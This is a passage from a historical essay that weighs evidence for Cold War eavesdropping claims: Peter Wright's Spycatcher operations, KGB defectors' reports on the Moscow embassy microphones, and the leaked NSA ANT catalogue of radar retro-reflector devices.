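Wright's claims can look better supported than they are because many writers repeat them. Anderson presents all three operations as fact in a review of Tim Tate's *To Catch a Spy* (2024), a history of the legal battle over the memoir. According to *To Catch A Spy*, a review of the same book on the website coldspur, Tate's endnotes too often lead only to a page of *Spycatcher*. Crypto Museum gives a date and a short description for each operation, and its references are two Wikipedia articles, the memoir itself, a television interview with Wright and an obituary. The Wikipedia article on Wright, as copied on Wikiwand's *Peter Wright (MI5 officer)*, introduces the operations with "According to his memoirs", a qualification that Anderson and Crypto Museum omit.

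Academic work on GCHQ and Suez makes much better use of released files, but its source for the microphone in the embassy is still pages 83 to 86 of *Spycatcher*. Judging by their references, Wright is the only source for ENGULF in all four accounts, and for STOCKADE in the three general ones, either directly or through one other work. Writers who repeat his story have also done little checking. Anderson, for example, dates Wright's work on the Great Seal bug to 1949, three years before the Americans found it.

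The authorised histories do little to fill the gap. GCHQ kept its diplomatic interception after 1945 outside the scope of John Ferris's history of the agency, *Behind the Enigma* (2020), so the book's omission of the operations Wright describes is not evidence against him. Christopher Andrew's history of MI5, *The Defence of the Realm* (2009), often cites only "Security Service Archives", which readers cannot inspect. Even if the book confirmed ENGULF, readers would have to take MI5's word for it.

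An account published before the memoir may still have come from Wright. On 22 November 1986 The Spectator (1986) reported the manuscript's claim that GCHQ had broken Egyptian codes during Suez. Wright had also been talking to journalists for years. Government lawyers concluded in 1981 that he was almost certainly the main source on Hollis for *Their Trade is Treachery*, by the journalist Chapman Pincher. Independent confirmation would have to come from someone with separate access, such as a GCHQ analyst, a Post Office engineer or a French security officer.

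### The Wilson plot and Wright's credibility

*Spycatcher* also alleges that thirty MI5 officers approved a plot against Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister. In 1987 MI5's director general, Antony Duff, conducted a four-month inquiry, and the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the House of Commons that he had found no truth in the stories.

On 13 October 1988 Wright discussed the claim on the BBC programme *Panorama*, in an exchange quoted in MI5's *The 'Wilson Plot'*. He said that the maximum had been "eight or nine", and very often only three. Asked how many had seriously joined him in trying to get rid of Wilson once the talking was over, he replied, "One, I should say." He then called that part of the book "unreliable". MI5 concludes that he had effectively discredited his own evidence. MI5 is not neutral, and Duff never contacted Wright during the inquiry, but Wright made these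 statements on film.

Wright's defenders can reasonably separate this from ENGULF. Wright was a hard-right officer who suspected trade union leaders and Wilson of working for Moscow, and his political chapters depend on suspicion and inference. His technical chapters describe equipment he built or tested, and readers can check them against the laws of physics. Tate told The Irish Times (*Spycatcher may have one final chapter*, 2024) that a good proportion of Wright's allegations had solid evidence behind them, but he called the campaign against Wilson unforgivable and accepted that it raised doubts about everything else Wright said.

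The separation is less clean than it sounds, because the figure of thirty was a count of Wright's own colleagues in events he had taken part in, not an inference about Wilson, and he reduced it to one under questioning. Some of his other errors also concern surveillance and signals. Cyril Mills, a former MI5 officer, complained that Wright had completely misrepresented his part in watching the Soviet embassy, and according to coldspur an internal MI5 inquiry later upheld the complaint. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper called Wright's approach "somewhat paranoid".

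Antony Percy, who writes coldspur, goes further and calls Wright a "consummate liar". In *HASP*, he examines a sentence in which Wright describes how the Allies collected Soviet messages during the Second World War, and finds an error in every clause. One error is serious, because Wright says that the Americans had the Soviet radio traffic to and from the United States, when nearly all Soviet traffic on that route went by commercial cable. Others are trivial, such as using the name GCHQ for a period before the organisation adopted it. Percy concedes that an American official history seems to support part of what Wright wrote about whether Churchill ordered work on Soviet ciphers to stop. Wright was careless in this sentence about events a decade before he joined MI5, but that doesn't show that he invented operations of his own.

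Andrew, MI5's authorised historian, is similarly critical and quotes an internal MI5 report from 1988 that catalogues Wright's fabrications. That report is closed too, so the case against Wright also depends partly on papers that only MI5's side can read.

Many historians use the book anyway, often because they have nothing else. Philip Davies's study of MI6 refers readers to *Spycatcher* for a "contested" British account of VENONA, the project that decrypted wartime Soviet messages. Percy objects that this practice has made a doubtful memoir the default authority. Citing the book is defensible if the historian says plainly that the claim is Wright's, as Davies did.

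Wright's readiness to report failures is weaker evidence of his reliability than it may seem, because the failures were useful to his case against Hollis. Farr recounts how Wright helped the Canadian police install microphones in the new Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1955. They worked but yielded nothing, because the Russians conducted their secret communications from a secure room in the centre of the building. When the Russians found the microphones in 1964, Wright wondered whether a traitor in British intelligence had warned them. His successes also helped his case, since methods that worked against Egypt and France but not against the Soviet Union seemed to point to a leak in London.

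The known errors tend to exaggerate Wright's own role or the number of people who agreed with him, so there is more reason to discount what he says about the effects of ENGULF and STOCKADE than what he says about how they worked. His expertise is only partly reassuring, because a man who knew the physics could also have made up a convincing operation. Outright invention still seems unlikely, because both stories involve GCHQ and many technicians, and no former colleague is known to have denied that the operations took place.

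### Does the attempted ban show that the book was true?

The government's campaign against the book did more for its reputation than any review. Robarge (2025), in *To Catch a Spy*, puts the cost at £3 million and ranks the affair among the most counterproductive attempts at censorship ever made. Almost four million copies eventually sold. Many readers drew a conclusion that depends on these steps:

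1. The government went to extraordinary lengths to stop the book.
2. A government does that only if the contents would do harm.
3. The contents could do harm only if they were true.
4. Therefore Wright's account of MI5's operations is true.

The government decided in August 1985 to go to court over Spycatcher and fought in several countries until 1991, but it had a reason to sue that did not depend on whether the book was true. According to an internal minute of 5 September 1986, quoted by The National Archives, its claim rested on Wright's duty of confidentiality "whether the allegations are true or false". Officials feared that other former officers would publish if Wright succeeded, which explains why the government carried on after imported copies were freely available and there was little left to keep secret.

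The government's treatment of Pincher is the best test of whether its response depended on the truth of the stories, because he had published much of the same material in 1981. In June 1980 the cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, suggested to Thatcher that Pincher, as a sympathetic journalist, could help to defuse the allegations against Hollis, and she agreed. The government obtained an early copy of his book and let it appear. If truth had determined the response, the government should have tried to stop Pincher as well. The obvious difference in 1985 was that a former officer wanted to publish under his own name.

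A false story can also do harm. An invented account of treason at the top of MI5 is damaging when it comes from someone who worked there, and ministers publicly denied the Wilson plot while they were still trying to ban the book that described it. coldspur divides the memoir's probable contents into true and dangerous, true and harmless, false and dangerous, false and harmless, and matters on which officials themselves were in the dark. The government objected to the whole memoir on a single principle, so we can't infer from the lawsuit which category ENGULF belongs in.

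The Spycatcher litigation supports Wright's claim to have been an insider, since he could owe a duty of confidentiality only because he had held a confidential post. It also suggests that the book contained some real secrets, because a book without any would have been a strange choice for a test case. But the litigation provides almost no evidence about any particular operation, because the government would have sued whether or not Wright's account of it was accurate.

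### What the government conceded in Australia

Some writers rely on the claim that the government admitted in court that *Spycatcher* was true. According to Anderson, the government invited the Australian court to assume, for the purposes of the case, that everything in the book was true. Thatcher's biographer Charles Moore writes that it admitted the truth of Wright's information "for the purposes of the court case alone". coldspur doubts Moore's account, noting that he gives no source and that the government's whole position was that the claims were too confidential to discuss.

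The two descriptions are compatible. Wright's lawyer, Malcolm Turnbull, later prime minister of Australia, had sent the government written questions about individual allegations. The government refused to answer, calling the questions vexatious and irrelevant. If the court assumed that every allegation was true, nobody had to argue over particular passages, and the government had less reason to hand over secret papers. It could then ask the judge to decide only whether Wright had the right to publish.

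A party may accept its opponent's facts for one case, without admitting they are true, because its legal argument is the same either way. The government's concession applied only in court, although Tate presents it as contradicting what ministers told Parliament. It made the case harder to win, since a court that assumed Wright's stories of lawbreaking were true had more reason to think the public should hear them. The High Court of Australia dismissed the final appeal in 1988. In the same year the House of Lords allowed British newspapers to publish the book's contents but upheld the lifelong duty of confidentiality.

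### The files that remain closed

The Cabinet Office was still withholding 32 files on the affair in August 2024, according to The Irish Times. Tate says in *National Insecurity* that the files should have become public by December 2019 and that the Cabinet Office blocked his requests for years.

Rulings by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the freedom of information regulator, show how the reasons for refusal changed. *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2019) found that the Cabinet Office could refuse a request because answering it would be too burdensome. Two years later someone asked for only the first two of the 32 files, which date from 1986 and 1987. ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2021) upheld a refusal under section 23, the security agencies' exemption. When a further request asked about the files' release to The National Archives, the Cabinet Office replied that it was not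 a valid request. ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2023) ruled that parts of the request were valid.

Some of the prime minister's files have since become public. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2023) lists one, covering October to December 1988, as released on 29 December 2023. The file containing Armstrong's suggestion about Pincher became public the same month. Moore had seen the suggestion years earlier, because the government gave him and at least one other writer access to papers it withheld from everyone else. Researchers can now compare what those writers quoted with the released files, and coldspur credits Tate with finding several passages that reviewers removed before release.

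The 32 files may contain little about emanations, since they concern a lawsuit. In a released minute from October 1986, Armstrong wrote that ministers had received the statements in Wright's manuscript that alleged illegal or improper acts, so somebody must have extracted them from the text. If MI5 or GCHQ made similar notes on the technical chapters, those notes are worth looking for, because they would be the first official judgement on ENGULF and STOCKADE to reach the public. France may have made its own assessment, since the book gave French officials good reason to find out how their London embassy's cipher machine had been wired in 1960. British secrecy law does not apply to French archives.

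## What defectors reported and what searches confirmed

Peter Wright's readers could not check his technical stories, but a defector tells his story first to a foreign service, which has files, technicians and other informants to check it against. Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018) describes how the FBI handled Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985. An agent took the interview tapes home each night, typed them up and sent the transcripts to colleagues, who compared them with what they already knew. These checks showed that Yurchenko's information was good but did not reveal what he wanted, and later that year he went back to the Soviet Union.

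A defector also has a reason to exaggerate, since his hosts may lose interest when his secrets run out. And his old service may have sent him with enough true information to make a false story believable.

The public usually sees much less than the interviewers did. CIA's (2026) review of a book about Oleg Lyalin, who left the KGB in London in 1971, notes that MI5's file on him is still sealed and that the book gives no citation for some important facts. Yuri Nosenko is an exception, largely because he claimed to know how the KGB had dealt with Lee Harvey Oswald, which brought many of his papers under the law that opened the records on President Kennedy's assassination. CIA's *The Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1967), a report of more than 700 pages, quotes his statements with their dates, so readers can separate much of what he said about microphones in the Moscow embassy before the 1964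 search from what he said afterwards.

### Three warnings

In 1956 a source high in the KGB sent the American ambassador in Moscow a written report and asked him not to discuss it inside the embassy. The source wrote that the KGB was listening to every room and had hidden the devices so well in the walls, floors and ceilings that even special instruments would not find them.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer in Helsinki, defected in December 1961. He knew of a microphone in the office of the minister counsellor, the American embassy's second-ranking diplomat in Moscow, because he had been visiting the KGB headquarters department that worked against Americans there when its chief ordered everyone to look for a missing eavesdropping report. He also said the KGB had installed many more microphones before 1953, when the Americans took over the building. His information circulated in Washington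 in the spring of 1962, but nobody searched, partly because, according to the State Department, it was not specific enough.

Nosenko approached the Americans in Geneva about two weeks later. He said he had been deputy chief of the KGB section covering the embassy in 1960 and 1961, and had received the microphone transcripts daily. He urged the CIA to stop the minister counsellor dictating aloud, and said the KGB was also listening to the three military attachés and the agricultural attaché. The CIA had just promised not to use his information without consulting him, which may explain why no search followed. He returned to Geneva in January 1964 with a list of 16 bugged offices, apartments and other rooms, including the embassy's two code rooms, and defected the following month.

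### Behind the radiator

The State Department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats* describes the search. Two technicians flew to Moscow and started with the military attaché's office on the tenth floor, one of the rooms on Nosenko's list. For ten days they pulled up the floor and hammered off the plaster, burning out a jackhammer, and found nothing. Then they cut the radiator from its pipe and saw a hole about five millimetres wide in the wall behind it. A microphone was about a foot inside the wall. It was an ordinary wired microphone, so it gave out no radio signal for a detector to pick up. An American official complained to *Time* that his side had been using its most modern equipment to look for what amounted to buried crystal sets.

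Published totals for the embassy microphones differ mainly because people counted at different stages. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, which Selman dates to 29 April 1964, reports 17 working microphones and a possible total of 39. The press reported more than 40. A damage report in October listed 50 identified microphones and two more inferred from the symmetry of the wiring, for the usual total of 52. A caption in the State Department's history gives 64, without explanation.

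The technicians found a microphone in every room that Nosenko had named. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the system covered nearly every outside room on five floors. Anyone who had picked outside rooms at random would have scored almost as well. Details that a guesser could easily have got wrong are a better test, and CIA recorded several:

| Statement | Made by | What technicians found in 1964 |
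|---|---|---|
| The minister counsellor's microphone was fading | Nosenko, June 1962 | It made clear recordings |
| About 20 microphones were dead | Nosenko, June 1962 | 16 were dead or unintelligible |
| The one in the Marines' bar had never worked | Nosenko, January 1964 | Dead or unintelligible |
| The KGB had nothing in the ambassador's office | Nosenko, June 1962 | A dead microphone |
| There was none in the security officer's room | Nosenko, date unclear | A dead microphone |

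The last two errors are what one would expect from a man who read transcripts but had never seen the installation plans, since he would not have known about a microphone that produced nothing. The first error is harder to explain. The Soviet receiving equipment may have been faulty, or, as Nosenko suspected, the Americans may have become more careful about what they said in that office.

His statements after the find deserve less weight. In May 1964 he recalled that most of the microphones were in the outer wall, but by then his questioners knew this and could have revealed it to him. In January 1965 he volunteered the story of the missing report and dated it to December 1960. Golitsyn had given the same month for his own visit, but his passport showed that he had been in Moscow in January. The matching dates may well have come from a common source, which could have been a KGB briefing or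 a careless interrogator. It is also possible that the hunt for the report really did run from December into January.

The search also found things that were not on Nosenko's list, including the metal grid in the attic floor that had puzzled Jeffrey Friedman in NSA's 1972 article. The State Department's history calls it an antenna. One of the technicians then went to Warsaw and, knowing from the Moscow find where to look, found 37 microphones behind the radiators of the new American embassy. A second network there had 17 more.

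### The code rooms

The KGB overheard disappointingly little in the code rooms. Nosenko said that the clerks seldom spoke and that the microphones mostly picked up machine noise. The KGB still passed the recordings to its Eighth Directorate, which broke codes. His account doesn't make clear whether the codebreakers wanted the machine noise or the groups of numbers that a clerk occasionally muttered to himself.

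NSA's damage report, which CIA quoted at length, concentrates on the noise of the machines. NSA concluded that the microphones were so close to the machines that the Soviets could have recovered the text of most messages to and from the embassy. The attachés' messages were at risk until October 1960, when the attachés put their cipher machine in a soundproof box. The State Department's messages were at risk until December 1962, except for Top Secret telegrams, which clerks enciphered by hand from October 1960. The sounds might also have revealed how the machines worked and, through that, the messages of other embassies that used the same cipher material.

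The embassy began using the special enclosures in December, a date Boak left out when he praised them in his lectures. His claim that they made the cipher operations immune can therefore apply only to the 16 months before the microphones were found. The microphones had already been in the walls for about ten years when the enclosures came into use.

NSA was describing what the Soviets could have done. Nosenko is the main witness to what they did, and his claims became weaker over time. On 11 June 1962 he said that the KGB was reading all the State Department's ciphers and that he saw the results every day. A day later he said it could read only some of them, and that he had seen deciphered texts ten or twelve times at most. Under hostile interrogation in 1965 he said that the KGB succeeded very seldom and that he never saw the documents. In 1962 he also spoke of the codebreaking as still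 going on, but after his defection he said it had stopped by the start of that year. Opening the walls could not settle any of this, because finding a microphone does not show what analysts learned from the recordings.

The State Department's *Estimate of Damage to U.S. Foreign Policy Interests*, written in October 1964 and published in 2001, looked for signs in Soviet conduct that intercepted messages had been used. It calls an extensive loss of classified information "virtually certain", partly on the word of an unnamed defector. Yet reviewers who examined 12 years of crises and negotiations could not trace any Soviet decision harmful to American interests to an intercepted message. Some of them found it hard to believe that the compromise had happened. The closest they came was a May 1953 cable about American plans to resume fighting in Korea, which may have helped persuade Moscow to accept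 an armistice. The memorandum suggests that the Soviets avoided acting on what they read to protect their source. That is plausible, but the lack of evidence would be explained equally well if they had read very little.

A remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is more suggestive. He told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that he had read Kohler's message opposing the sale of large pipe to the Soviet Union. Kohler said that since August 1962 he and his staff had drafted everything for encryption by hand or in a protected room. If he sent the message between then and December, the KGB probably did not overhear it being dictated, which makes the noise of the cipher machine a serious possibility as the source. But Khrushchev described the message inaccurately, so he may have been bluffing, or repeating what a human source had told the KGB.

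### Was Nosenko genuine?

Several senior CIA officers came to believe that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them. Golitsyn had told them that the KGB was running a vast disinformation programme against the West. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years while its officers argued about whether he was a genuine defector, and both sides of the argument could cite the microphones as evidence.

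Nosenko's defenders could point out that 42 of the 52 microphones were still active and that the KGB had no obvious reason to give them away. A sceptic could answer that Golitsyn had already exposed the system, that the new enclosures had cut it off from the cipher machines, and that Nosenko himself described it as dying. Some CIA officers also believed that Moscow had sacrificed valuable operations before, letting Heinz Felfe, its agent in West German intelligence, uncover them to advance his career. The find proved that Nosenko had told the truth about the microphones, but it did not show whether he was a genuine defector, since a planted one would also have told the truth about them.

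The FBI accepted Nosenko as genuine in September 1968 because of the rest of his information. It concluded that he could not have learned so much from a KGB briefing alone, and that the KGB had nothing apparent to gain by disclosing it. The CIA's Office of Security also found him genuine and judged that his earlier lies did not matter. The agency's counterintelligence staff still disagreed, arguing in January 1969 that accepting Nosenko meant repudiating Golitsyn, whom it called "the only proven reliable source" on the KGB for the period in question.

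That argument extends Golitsyn's credibility much too far. He had brought more than 20 KGB documents with him, and his leads had exposed real spies. CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal study of the affair, describes how officers who had relied on facts they could verify came to rely also on his "often very theoretical generalizations". No physical search could test the claim of a worldwide deception plan. Nosenko's credibility is limited in the same way, since the microphones are good evidence for what he said about microphones but very little for what he said about ciphers.

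CIA's *The Monster Plot* also has weaknesses. Its team came from the same part of the CIA that had mishandled the case. Two versions are public. One names James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, while the second gives only his title. The second version also states that Nosenko's details reached the State Department in March and June 1964 and led to the discovery that began in April, but the June details came too late to have done so. The State Department's history has the opposite fault of crediting Nosenko's tip and leaving out Golitsyn. Though hostile to Nosenko, the 1967 report says that technicians searched "largely" because of what he had told the CIA, which seems a fair division of the credit.

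### Viktor Sheymov's word

Viktor Sheymov worked on the security of Soviet communications in the KGB's Eighth Chief Directorate. The CIA secretly brought him, his wife and their daughter to the United States in 1980, and he published a memoir, *Tower of Secrets*, in 1993. Kirkus Reviews notes that he wrote it in the third person, which makes it harder to tell what he saw from what he reconstructed. According to Publishers Weekly, the escape is the core of the book.

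The escape is also the best-confirmed part. Espionage History Archive's *Treachery at Lubyanka* (2015), which tells the story from the Russian side, agrees that the family vanished. In the memoir, the KGB thought Sheymov was dead and did not learn of his defection for ten years, but in the Russian account, KGB officers were almost certain that somebody had taken the family abroad. Neither source is impartial, and Sheymov could not have watched the investigation himself.

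The new American embassy in Moscow is the obvious test of what defectors reported about technical collection. Construction began in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* describes how American specialists found a great many objects hidden in the concrete. In December 1991 the head of the KGB handed over plans of the system. The building was certainly bugged, but this does little to show that Sheymov was reliable. NZPA's *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* reported in 1987 that an assistant secretary of state had told Congress that the government knew of bugging there in 1979, before Sheymov left. Newspapers then covered the scandal for years before his memoir appeared.

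A dated record of his first interviews could show what he said in 1980, but none seems to be public. Without one, there is only his word for anything he wrote about Soviet eavesdropping beyond the known bugs. He is a better witness on defence, because in his position he would have known which attacks the KGB feared and how it protected its own cipher rooms.

### Methods that came later

A defector's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as he changes jobs. Nosenko left the embassy section at the start of 1962, and his information about the microphones after that came from a colleague, who said that the KGB was losing everything. Technicians later found most of the microphones still active.

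In January 1965 Nosenko told the CIA that in 1960 and 1961 the KGB had rejected plans to place temporary devices in American buildings, for fear of discovery and scandal. Even if true, this would have been a poor guide to the 1970s, since the first bugged typewriter left for the US embassy in Moscow in 1976.

Nosenko was more useful on the pressures that led to such methods. He said that the old microphones were wearing out, the KGB could not get into the American embassy to install new ones, and the Party leadership wanted the lost material back. Someone reading this in 1964 could reasonably have expected the KGB to try bugging objects that the Americans would bring into the embassy themselves. But the only response Nosenko reported was a greater effort to recruit code clerks, and nothing he said pointed to magnets in a typewriter.

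Sheymov was still in the KGB when the first bugged typewriters went to Moscow. But according to NSA's history, the warning that led to their discovery came from an ally in 1983, three years after he left. He may have reported them and been ignored, but more likely he never knew about them, since the KGB told few of its own officers about such operations. A defector's failure to mention a method is therefore weak evidence that his service lacked it, even for the years when he worked there.

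## Leaked documents on American collection equipment

Yuri Nosenko and Viktor Sheymov could tell the CIA only what they remembered. The advantage of leaked papers is that officials wrote them for each other, with prices and specifications. On 29 December 2013 *Der Spiegel* published nearly 50 pages of an internal catalogue of NSA surveillance equipment, which describes devices without naming targets. Newspapers had already begun to report on a list of NSA operations against embassies, which came from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. It names the targets but barely describes the devices used.

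### Seven pages of radar equipment

NSA's *ANT Product Data* is a catalogue produced by ANT, a unit of the agency's hacking division, Tailored Access Operations. Its pages are dated from June 2008 to April 2009, and most are marked for declassification in January 2032. *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) presented the catalogue as proof that the agency already had ways into many ordinary devices. Most pages concern software for firewalls and servers, or equipment for tracking mobile phones. Seven pages, all from the same office, describe a system that uses a radar beam to collect information from computers and rooms.

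| Device | Function | Page dated | Unit price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEMASTER | Retro-reflector for a monitor's picture | July 2008 | $30 | Operational, made as needed |
| SURLYSPAWN | Retro-reflector for keystrokes | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing in development |
| LOUDAUTO | Retro-reflector for room audio | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing in development |
| TAWDRYYARD | Beacon for finding RAGEMASTER devices | April 2009 | $30 | Signal processing in development |
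| CTX4000 | Portable radar | July 2008 | Not given | Operational, near the end of its service life |
| PHOTOANGLO | Replacement radar, developed with GCHQ | July 2008 | $40,000 (planned) | In development |
| NIGHTWATCH | Computer that rebuilds the picture | July 2008 | Not given | At the end of its service life |

RAGEMASTER sits inside a VGA cable, the analogue type that connected most monitors at the time. It is usually in the ferrite lump that suppresses interference. It taps only the wire that carries the red signal, because NSA's engineers had found through testing that red gave the clearest picture. SURLYSPAWN taps the line between a keyboard and the computer. It needs no software on the target, and an agent has to touch the machine only once.

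LOUDAUTO contains a microphone that picks up speech at normal office volume from more than 20 feet away. The page gives no distance between the microphone and the radar.

### How the echo carries information

The operator has to pick a retro-reflector's echo out of the much stronger reflections from the rest of the room. SURLYSPAWN makes this easier with a square wave, a signal that flips between high and low at a preset rate. The keyboard's data push that rate slightly up or down, and the square wave switches the strength of the reflection. In simplified form, the radar receives

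$$r(t) = \left[A + B\,s(t)\right]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Here *f*<sub>c</sub> is the beam's frequency, *A* is the steady echo from the room, *B* is the much smaller part that the device controls, and *s*(*t*) is the square wave. If the square wave repeats *f*<sub>0</sub> times a second, the room's echo stays at *f*<sub>c</sub>, while the strongest part of the device's signal appears at *f*<sub>c</sub> + *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>c</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>, so a filter can separate the two. A reader commenting on Schneier's post *SURLYSPAWN* (2014) pointed out that if *f*<sub>0</sub> is above the range of hearing, nobody will notice a whine in a nearby loudspeaker, and the signal falls outside the band that many bug detectors examine.

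RAGEMASTER lets the picture signal modulate the beam directly. The operator then has to find the monitor's line and frame rates, and NIGHTWATCH can average up to 65,536 frames to reduce the noise. If the noise is random, averaging *N* frames improves the ratio of picture to noise by √*N* in voltage, so the maximum gain is a factor of 256. But collecting that many frames takes about 18 minutes at 60 frames a second, and the picture must not change during that time. The method would work much better on a document left open on the screen than on one that somebody was typing.

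The LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD retro-reflectors both contain batteries, so Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* overstates in describing retro-reflectors as needing no connection to a power source and lasting more or less forever. The batteries power only the switching, because the radar supplies the energy that returns to the listener. A coin cell therefore keeps TAWDRYYARD running for months or years.

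TAWDRYYARD is also the only one of the four reflectors with a stated radar range. An operator could find it "quite easily" within 50 feet. The beam weakens on the way in and the echo weakens again on the way out, so in open space the power of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance:

$$P_{\text{echo}} \propto \frac{P_{\text{beam}}}{d^{4}}$$

The CTX4000 produced up to 2 watts by itself and up to 1 kilowatt with external amplifiers. Five hundred times the power would multiply the range by the fourth root of 500, or about 4.7. If the 50-foot range was for a 2-watt beam, a 1-kilowatt beam might reach about 240 feet. This is only a guide to scale, because the page doesn't state the power used, walls would shorten the range and a better antenna would extend it. A kilowatt beam would also be much easier for the target to detect.

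### What the status lines prove

The pages are strong evidence that NSA had fielded equipment for reading screens. RAGEMASTER was operational, and two older pieces of equipment had been in service long enough to need replacing. The pages also contain some evidence that the equipment was used. TAWDRYYARD was meant to help operators find "deployed RAGEMASTER units", which makes sense only if somebody had installed some or was about to. The NIGHTWATCH page describes how a user forwards captured frames to NSA headquarters for analysts to study.

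The case for the keyboard and audio devices is weaker. The hardware existed in April 2009, but the processing to turn an echo into text or speech was unfinished. However, LOUDAUTO could already work with a commercial spectrum analyser.

None of the seven pages names a target or gives the number of devices built or installed, or how often they worked. Other pages in the catalogue do record deployment. One implant for Cisco firewalls had been "widely deployed", and one for SIM cards was ready but unused. The omission may mean the retro-reflectors saw little use, but a different office wrote the firewall and SIM card pages and may have filled in the form differently.

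The $30 price excludes the radar, the operators, and the work of getting a doctored cable into an embassy. NSA built LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD from commercial parts so that nobody could trace them to the agency. A government that found one might therefore have been unable to prove whose it was, which is another reason few American devices appear in the public record.

The RAGEMASTER page uses the name VAGRANT for collecting a monitor's picture, and describes the implant as making this collection "easier" by providing "a target for RF flooding". NSA could therefore presumably collect the picture without an implant in some cases, by aiming a beam at an unmodified monitor. NIGHTWATCH could also take its input from a general-purpose receiver, so it may have processed screens that operators intercepted passively.

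NSA blanked the text under two headings in Jeffrey Friedman's 1972 article, one of which is "Flooding". The catalogue shows that by 2008 the agency's engineers used the word for illuminating a target with radio energy and reading what came back. The word's meaning could have changed in 36 years, but the later usage is good evidence that Friedman was writing about active attacks.

### Who leaked the catalogue?

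*Der Spiegel* has never identified its source for the catalogue. Snowden probably had nothing to do with the leak, though many people assumed he was the source, and Hackaday (2014), a website for electronics hobbyists, thanked him by name. The journalist James Bamford searched Snowden's collection and found no reference to the catalogue. NSA officials also did not believe that the program Snowden used to gather files had reached it.

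*Der Spiegel*'s own articles support the same conclusion. *Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?* (2017) notes that the magazine published several other NSA hacking documents that day and credited only one slide to Snowden, although newspapers were usually proud to name him. Jacob Appelbaum, an activist and journalist, had a byline on both main articles, but Laura Poitras, who had received documents from Snowden, did not have one on the catalogue story.

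In *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, the security specialist Schneier attributes the catalogue to a second leaker, who also revealed that NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. He guessed that the leaker was an NSA employee or contractor in Germany, or a German intelligence officer with access to NSA documents. He had heard privately that NSA knew of a second person.

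The 2017 article suggests San Antonio, Texas, instead. Only two sets of documents from NSA's centre there had become public. One accompanied *Der Spiegel*'s articles, and the other came from the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Bamford argued that those tools also came from a second insider, because they were not in Snowden's collection. But the person who took the files may not have published them, and a clue reported in 2020 might link the Shadow Brokers to Russian intelligence. The San Antonio theory also depends on the small number of published documents from NSA's regional centres, so a single new leak could weaken it.

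The source matters because a hostile service could have altered the pages or held some back. Outright forgery is very unlikely. The Shadow Brokers released working software under names that appear in the catalogue, which is evidence that its software pages are authentic. There is less evidence of this kind for the radar pages. The CTX4000 page mentions two types of collection, VAGRANT and DROPMIRE, that also appear in Snowden's documents. But newspapers had printed both names before *Der Spiegel* published the catalogue, so a forger could have copied them.

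### The list of embassy operations

The list from Snowden's collection is named after SIGADs, the designators that NSA uses to mark where intelligence was collected. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Close Access SIGADS* (2014) dates the list to 10 September 2010 and its release to 13 May 2014. The French newspaper *Le Monde* had already published the French entries in October 2013. Each target inside the United States had the designator US-3136, followed by two letters for the location and method.

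Definitions of the methods appear at the end of NSA's *Close Access SIGADS*:

| Term | What NSA collected | Emanation or implant |
|---|---|---|
| DROPMIRE | Emanations, passively with an antenna; output of laser printers | Emanation |
| MAGNETIC | Magnetic emanations, with a sensor | Emanation |
| OCEAN | Computer screens, with an optical system | Probably emanation |
| VAGRANT | Computer screens | Could be either |
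| HIGHLANDS | Data from implants | Implant |
| MINERALIZE | Data from an implant on a local network | Implant |
| BLACKHEART | Data from an FBI implant | Implant |
| DEWSWEEPER | Data from a tap on a USB connection | Implant |

Other terms cover methods such as copying a hard drive. The definition of OCEAN specifies "raster-based" screens, which draw a picture line by line. A telescope pointed at a window would not need the screen to work that way, so the system may have rebuilt the picture from the flicker of the light. VAGRANT could involve a RAGEMASTER implant in the cable or, if the catalogue's wording means what it seems to, no implant.

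The named targets are evidence that NSA used this equipment. The version of NSA's *Close Access SIGADs* (2013) in *Le Monde* lists HIGHLANDS and VAGRANT against the French mission to the United Nations in New York, and HIGHLANDS and collection from the telephone exchange against the French embassy in Washington. The full version also lists VAGRANT against Vietnam's UN mission and HIGHLANDS against its Washington embassy. Both Vietnamese entries carry an asterisk, meaning that NSA had dropped the target or soon would. The list was evidently being kept up to date, which makes it better evidence of real operations than a plan or proposal would be.

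The entries for HIGHLANDS show only that NSA had implants in diplomatic buildings. The best case of emanation collection from a named target is the European Union. *New NSA Leaks Show how US is Bugging its European Allies* (MacAskill and Borger, 2013) reported that one of Snowden's documents described 38 embassies and missions as targets. A version of the story in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes three operations against the EU delegation in Washington, which had about 90 staff. Two used implants and the third, probably DROPMIRE, used antennas. The newspaper adds that the FBI or the CIA may have run some of the operations.

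The documents describe DROPMIRE inconsistently. The Dhaka Tribune (2013) quotes a 2007 document in which DROPMIRE is "implanted on the Cryptofax at the EU embassy, DC". The delegation used this encrypted fax machine to send reports to foreign ministries in Europe. In July 2008 the catalogue listed DROPMIRE as one of the main uses of the CTX4000, a radar. The 2010 list defines it as passive, and the entry on laser printers specifies, with a capitalised "NOT", that it involved no implant.

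DROPMIRE may have referred to signals from printers and fax machines, which NSA collected by different means at different times. Or the official who wrote "implanted" in 2007 may have been careless. In either case, a code name in a leaked document is not enough to show whether an operation was passive.

None of these papers shows what the collectors read. A designator lets analysts label a report with its origin, but it doesn't prove that there were many reports or that they were useful.

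### Copies built by outsiders

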